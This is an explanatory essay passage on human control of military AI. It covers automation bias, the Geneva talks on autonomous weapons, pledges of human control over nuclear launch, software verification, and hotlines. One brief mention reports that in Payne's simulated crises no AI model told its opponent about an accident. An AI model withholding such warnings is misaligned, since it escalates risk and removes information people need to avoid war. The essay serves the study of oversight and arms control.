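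According to Varella, OpenAI's contract reportedly bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but does not require human control, so the clause might exclude very little. The department can also rewrite its policy without asking OpenAI. Varella cites five academics who argue that companies can't be the last barrier against unreasonable government demands. Congress could set a limit that a new contract or a new defence secretary could not remove.

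### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

All of these arrangements rely on a person in charge to notice when the software is wrong. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested part of that assumption in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how well tested and competent they said the adviser was.

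In one experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, accepting the machine's answer too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If training affects officers in the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse supervisors than no course at all. But the experiment compared different people with different levels of knowledge, so it can't show that training has this effect. The participants were also members of the public identifying pictures, and no lives depended on their answers.

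A 1999 experiment shows how a computer aid can weaken attention. The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students perform a simulated flying task with gauges that were always accurate. Some students also had a computer that pointed out important events. When the computer missed an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

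Soldiers have made similar mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the operators' training had concentrated on recognising threats, with too little attention to false alarms. In early April another Patriot missile killed an American navy pilot.

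But people can also ignore a machine that is right. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but men in the control room reported it descending towards them. The crew was in a gunfight with Iranian boats and expected an air attack. A rule making it easier to overrule the computer would not have saved the airliner.

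The number of wrong targets attacked depends on both the accuracy of the software and the care of the reviewer, as a hypothetical example shows. If software proposes 1,000 targets and 90% are correct, a careful reviewer who catches 80 of the 100 mistakes lets 20 through. If better software is right 95% of the time, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only 10 of the 50 mistakes, 40 get through. The armed forces then attack twice as many wrong targets, even though their software is more accurate. If the better software also lets them attack ten times as often, they will attack 400 wrong targets.

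This is the danger of what the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called "nominal human control" in a statement to the experts (GCSP, 2024). The person is present and signs, but hardly affects the result. Armed forces could measure how often this happens. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether staff notice them, and a targeting staff could do the same with false targets that are never passed to a weapon. An officer who approved most of the false targets would be providing little oversight.

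### The case for delegation and the case for control

The military reasons for giving weapons more autonomy are strong. Jamming makes remote control unreliable, as it has for Ukraine's drone pilots. A ship facing 30 missiles at once can't wait for an officer to approve each shot. Autonomy also lets an army short of soldiers send out more machines than it has pilots to fly them. Speed risks escalation, but a commander whose enemy already uses such weapons may feel he has to use them too.

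Some governments also make a humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons. According to an automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegation said in September 2026 that these weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm. A machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and a more accurate weapon may need less explosive. Autonomous weapons could reduce harm, but this has to be shown for a particular weapon in a particular place. Human control doesn't guarantee humane conduct either. Ukrainian civilians have described drones hunting them on the way to the shops, and NPR reports that people were flying those drones.

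The legal case for human control starts from existing rules. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a Lieber Institute post based on Sari's paper, treats the ability to select a target without a person as the defining feature of an autonomous weapon. Lawyers therefore have to decide whether a commander can meet this duty to verify beforehand, by testing the weapon and limiting its use, or whether someone has to look at the actual target.

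The answer probably depends on what the weapon is meant to attack. A commander who knows that a stretch of desert contains only enemy tanks has already done most of the checking. He can't do that in advance for "men with rifles" in a town, because they may include policemen and farmers. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are also protected, and Georgia Haines, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, told NPR that machines may not recognize the signals that they are.

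In a paper for the experts' last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and not houses or lorries that become targets only because of how the enemy is using them. These limits would give up some military advantage but keep autonomy where mistakes are least likely.

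Others object even to an accurate machine. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous killing a moral red line. On this view, a person should think before taking a life and answer for it afterwards. If a machine kills the wrong person, the commander may say that he could not foresee it, the programmer that he never chose the target, and the company that the army misused its product. Better record-keeping and clear legal responsibility would help establish who is accountable. They would not satisfy someone who thinks killing by machine is wrong in itself, but that person has to explain why more deaths at human hands would be better if accurate machines killed fewer people.

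### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have pursued these arguments under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers, but the treaty does not deal with the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

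After informal meetings from 2014, the parties set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that people cannot delegate their legal responsibility to machines. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* says the United States helped draft the principles and still cites them. At the December 2021 review conference, about 40 countries wanted new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) identifies Russia, the United States, India and Israel as mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The conference agreed only to ten more days of talks.

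Support kept growing outside the convention, which worked by consensus. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The convention's experts had a mandate from 2023 to write "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Their Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, guided 30 days of formal meetings over three years, using a draft that he kept revising.

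The experts first had to agree on what an autonomous weapon was. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), defined it as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The definition applied even if a person had set the parameters of the target. Otherwise a government could have avoided it by entering a description of what to attack.

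An automatic UN transcript of the last session, in September 2026, records how the chairman wanted governments to read the final version. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent. It covers a weapon if the people planning the attack choose only a category of target, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which ones to attack. It does not cover a weapon if the planners have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified. Because the weapon might behave the same way in both cases, an inspector would need to find out what its commander knew to tell which case applied.

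Human control was the harder subject. Varella reports that in March the American delegation rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this too weak, since an officer can act in good faith and still have no means of stopping a weapon. The final report does affirm that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply.

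The experts officially adopted the text by consensus on 4 September, though they had stopped the clock and finished in the early hours of the 5th. Human Rights Watch lists what Russia, the United States and others had removed by then, including references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The scope also narrowed from all international law to the law of armed conflict. Some of what was removed survived in another form, because in den Bosch told governments a week later that people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

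Governments also disagreed about what they had accepted. Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the report only restated obligations each state already had, and that control did not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its form. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" A country that requires an operator's approval for every strike and one that only sets a time limit could both claim to follow the text.

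The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and NPR reported before the conference that Washington wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines instead. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), and delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

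The parties gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop", Yeni Şafak reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the task was to "elaborate" an instrument, and acknowledged that this would need intensive negotiations whatever the mandate called it. The experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. Thöni said it could be binding, non-binding or a mixture.

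This goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the experts wrote only elements of an instrument. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in October 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a General Assembly committee vote. The opponents gave up little, because they can block a treaty in 2028 as they did in 2026 and keep building the weapons until then.

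Supporters could write their own treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997. The United States never joined that treaty, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile, according to NPR. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also shame some of the countries that don't join. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the landmine ban since 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. Governments with that fear would be slow to give up autonomous weapons, which keep working when the enemy jams radio signals.

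## Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons, 2022–2026

Since 2022 several governments have promised to keep the authority to launch nuclear weapons in human hands. They made these promises outside the Geneva talks, which do not deal with launch authority. Most of the promises are only a sentence or two long, so their scope depends on a few words.

### Control over what?

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise, in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes their commitment to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the people who interpret warnings and prepare advice. Shanahan, a retired US Air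 Force general who led some of the Pentagon's early work on AI, points out that the working paper does not mention AI. An early version of the State Department's political declaration on military AI used nearly the same words, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in the White House's wording, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary echoed this wording. The pledge does not cover the information used to make that decision.

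Both governments gave up little in the Lima statement, since neither had proposed to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement still had some value, because China had long resisted nuclear talks of any kind and because a leader who has publicly promised human control would find it harder to threaten an automatic launch like the one Schwartz and Horowitz described to their survey respondents.

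But Biden and Xi did not specify when a person has to decide. Suppose a president switches on a system that will retaliate by itself if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with him. He could claim that he made the decision when he switched it on, even though nobody would weigh the evidence at the moment of launch. American officials similarly say that a commander exercises judgment when he releases an autonomous weapon.

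### What Congress has written into law

Congress set a policy on AI and nuclear weapons in the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year. The policy, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. AI also should not compromise the working of the weapons or the checks that an order comes from the command authorities. The section therefore protects the steps that follow the president's decision. Congress wrote "should not" and attached no penalty or testing requirement.

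*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the nearly two dozen AI provisions in the next year's act. One requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon. Another requires it to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but only those with at least 500 users a year. The assessment might never cover a model used by a small nuclear planning staff.

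The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would go further and ban using AI to decide a nuclear launch, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Even this ban would not cover advice that AI gives before the decision. The House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Salem, 2026, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*), and the two chambers had to agree on one text before it could become law.

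### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly set a wider but non-binding standard on 1 December 2025. Its Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control and communications*, demands "human control and oversight" of the whole nuclear command system, including any part that uses AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

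A committee of all UN members had approved the draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations recorded the final vote as 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China therefore abstained, and India and Pakistan apparently did too.

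France and Britain voted against the resolution even though it takes note of their own promise of human control. The resolution also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is hard to accept for governments that rely on deterrence. They may also have disliked a "demand" about their command systems from states without nuclear weapons. The vote suggests that the opponents will not let the General Assembly define what human control requires, but it is poor evidence that they want machines to launch missiles. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

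That divide appeared again on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called at a UN conference for human control of all such weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### Two summits and an oral account

Trump and Xi returned to the subject when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. Before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. After the summit, each government published its own account, both quoted in War on the Rocks. The US government announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel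 for SI incidents". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government wrote that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control".

The Chinese sentence covers all AI, so it is broader than the Lima statement, but it is vaguer and does not mention nuclear weapons. The American account has more practical detail but no general principle of human control.

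It is unclear whether the planned exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, but press accounts do not identify their conversation as a session of the new dialogue. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* attribute the agreement to Bessent alone, and neither reports confirmation from China.

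If Bessent described it accurately, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it applies to conventional as well as nuclear operations. But it is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for example by pressing a button when software tells him to. Nobody can settle what the two leaders meant without an agreed text, and a later government could reasonably say that it never saw one.

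Russia did not take part in that understanding, but Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November for a declaration that repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 sentence about nuclear war. The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* says the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI. But Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026) does not include AI in its detailed list of the declaration's contents, which covers even fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials.

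Russia has come closest to a joint pledge in the five-power statement of January 2022. According to the text in TASS's *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны. Полный текст*, each government says it will maintain and strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use. The statement does not mention AI, and each government can choose its own measures. Russia therefore appears to have made no joint promise about human control of nuclear AI.

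### Five places to lose a decision

Almost all of these promises concern the launch decision, the part of nuclear command that leaders are least likely to hand over to AI. Shanahan worries more about the systems around that decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and many ordinary intelligence and conventional military systems feed into them. An error in one of those feeder systems could reach the president without anyone in nuclear command knowing that AI had played a part.

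It is hard to tell how far nuclear-armed states have gone in putting AI into their nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any of them intended to do so directly. A year later, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian forces were racing to do so. Kimball names no particular nuclear systems, and governments publish little that could settle the matter. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) had to rely partly on technical journals, press reports and industry reports to compare China, India and the United States, because their official positions were unclear.

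American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. A person could keep formal authority over each function and still lose much of the actual control.

Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world. Officers dismissed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing separate sensors. If satellites and radars each gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently of each other, both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. If a single program interpreted both sets of data and wrongly reported an attack on one day in 10,000, false alarms that both sensors seemed to confirm would be about a hundred times as common. The officer on duty would still approve the warning, but he would no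 longer have two independent reasons to believe it. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026 over false intelligence produced by AI. The article gives few details, so it is hard to judge how great the danger was.

Most planning happens long before a crisis. Software could match weapons to thousands of targets and estimate the casualties from each strike, and planners would then approve the finished plan. In 1914 the Kaiser found that he could not order a war his staff had not prepared. A president might face the same problem if he wanted to spare a particular command post and his planners could not explain why it was on the list or what else in the plan depended on destroying it.

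The pledges focus on decision-making, which in American doctrine includes assessment, review and consultation as well as the president's choice. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" while remaining subordinate to human authority. Faster decision-making can weaken that authority. If software produces a recommendation in 30 seconds, officials may cut the time for advisers to disagree, and the president would still decide but would hear fewer assessments, perhaps one instead of four.

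Force direction means carrying out the president's order, and it also includes ending an attack and disabling or destroying weapons. If the president orders a strike on ten airfields and the enemy destroys some of the missiles assigned to it, software might reassign their targets to other missiles within seconds. One of the replacements might cross a third country, or its launch might look like the start of a larger attack. The crew that fires it performs the "positive human action" that Congress wants. But crews check whether an order is authentic, and they cannot know whether the president would have accepted the new assignments. None of the pledges promises that he could stop the attack once it had begun.

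Force management covers the assignment, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. It may be the safest place for AI in peacetime. In a crisis, however, a program designed to protect missiles might recommend sending more submarines to sea and moving launchers out of their garrisons. A logistics officer could approve this as a sensible precaution, but the enemy's intelligence service might take it for preparation to strike. The president might not know that his forces had sent any signal.

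Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would do little to help a president who had five minutes to decide and no time to check the software's output. It would be more useful in exercises, where officers could repeat the assessment without the software and see whether the recommendation changed.

Kimball calls the principle of a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definition of it. He proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. One version might be a physical connection that carries data from warning software to a command post but can't carry orders from the software to the missiles. The software then couldn't launch missiles itself, but its warnings could still alarm the people with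 the power to launch them.

### Why software is hard to verify

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit a base and count missiles, which are large, take years to build and do not change from one day to the next. Software is harder to inspect because engineers can copy it in seconds, hide it on an ordinary computer and change it after the inspectors leave. One setting may determine whether a system waits for an officer's approval or goes ahead after 20 seconds without a reply.

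Inspectors could compare a program's digital fingerprint with that of an approved copy. But they would also have to confirm that every relevant machine was running the approved program and that no other route led to the weapons. The host government would have strong reasons to refuse that much access, because knowing how a command system works makes it easier to attack. War on the Rocks adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, which makes cheating hard to detect and governments reluctant to reveal what they have.

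Reading the code would not be enough in any case. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can reliably predict from them what it will do in every situation. Tests can also miss rare errors. If a system makes a dangerous error in one situation out of 10,000, an inspector who runs 1,000 independent tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). To be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 10,000, the inspector would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real nuclear crises, and nobody has data from enough of them.

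A promise of human control is further complicated because it depends partly on how people would act. An inspector might confirm that a launch needs two officers to turn their keys, but not that those officers or their president would have the time and information to refuse in a war. Governments could still show each other evidence that is hard to fake, such as physical switches and the procedures that crews follow in exercises. This might make a fully automatic launch system harder to hide, but it would reveal little about how software shapes warnings and advice.

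### Hotlines and agreed signals

Governments that can't verify each other's software can still agree on how to behave when something goes wrong. Diplomats call such voluntary arrangements confidence-building measures, and they are meant to make rivals' actions easier to understand. War on the Rocks argues that the new American–Chinese dialogue and incident channel are measures of this kind, because they would neither limit AI nor be enforceable.

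Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to establish centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. A similar channel for AI could be useful if an American underwater drone malfunctioned near a Chinese submarine base. Washington could report the fault, describe the drone's course and ask China not to treat it as part of an attack. In Payne's simulated crises, no model told its opponent about an accident, so people should probably keep the decision to notify for themselves.

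The other side also has to believe the message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely, and expects Washington to report an accident after 90% of real accidents and 30% of deliberate attacks. The message then raises Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 75%. If Beijing instead expects Washington to report an accident after 90% of deliberate attacks, its estimate stays at 50%. Washington could make its claim more believable by recalling its other drones or handing over the drone's data, which an attacker would be less willing to do.

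A message also has to reach someone who can act on it. In 1995, Norway's notice of a research rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews. After American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline cannot help if one government thinks silence will put more pressure on the other. India and Pakistan arranged their ceasefire of May 2025 over an existing military hotline, when both wanted to stop fighting.

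Leaders have less to do in the middle of a crisis if their countries have already agreed on rules of behaviour. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and some collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and refrain from simulating attacks. They also promised not to shine searchlights on the bridges of passing ships, the sort of harassment that had helped to alarm the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not limit the number or type of ships, so neither navy had to reveal much to comply.

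In 2021 Michael Horowitz and the American analyst Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. It might set a minimum distance from crewed ships, a radio signal identifying a vessel as uncrewed, and a standard manoeuvre for backing away. Programming vessels to make and recognise that manoeuvre would reduce the risk, which Wong and colleagues noted after their war game, that machines miss attempts to de-escalate. Navies would not need to inspect each other's software, because they could see whether a vessel turned away.

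Such rules meet a practical need. In December 2016 a Chinese navy boat seized an American underwater drone that was collecting ocean data in the South China Sea, near the ship that had launched it. Nobody was hurt, and China returned the drone five days later. A similar seizure could be more dangerous if the drone were armed, or if its software treated the approaching boat as a threat.

Sceptics have good grounds for expecting little from these measures, since governments can easily abandon them. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it owed other European states under the Vienna Document of 2011. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating can become an end in itself, with officials meeting regularly but changing nothing that commanders do. China has its own reason for caution, because rules that make close encounters safer may make it easier for American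 forces to operate near its coast. Schelling saw a similar motive in Moscow's reluctance to arrange wartime communications.

The sceptics' case is strongest when a government wants a confrontation or has already started a war. It is weaker for accidents that neither side wants, which were the main concern of the 1972 agreement. If Chinese and American drones normally kept their distance, a sudden breach by one side would also give the other some warning that its rival's intentions may have changed. An incidents agreement would also be easier to start than a treaty on nuclear AI, because two navies could try it in one stretch of sea and compare their records after a year.
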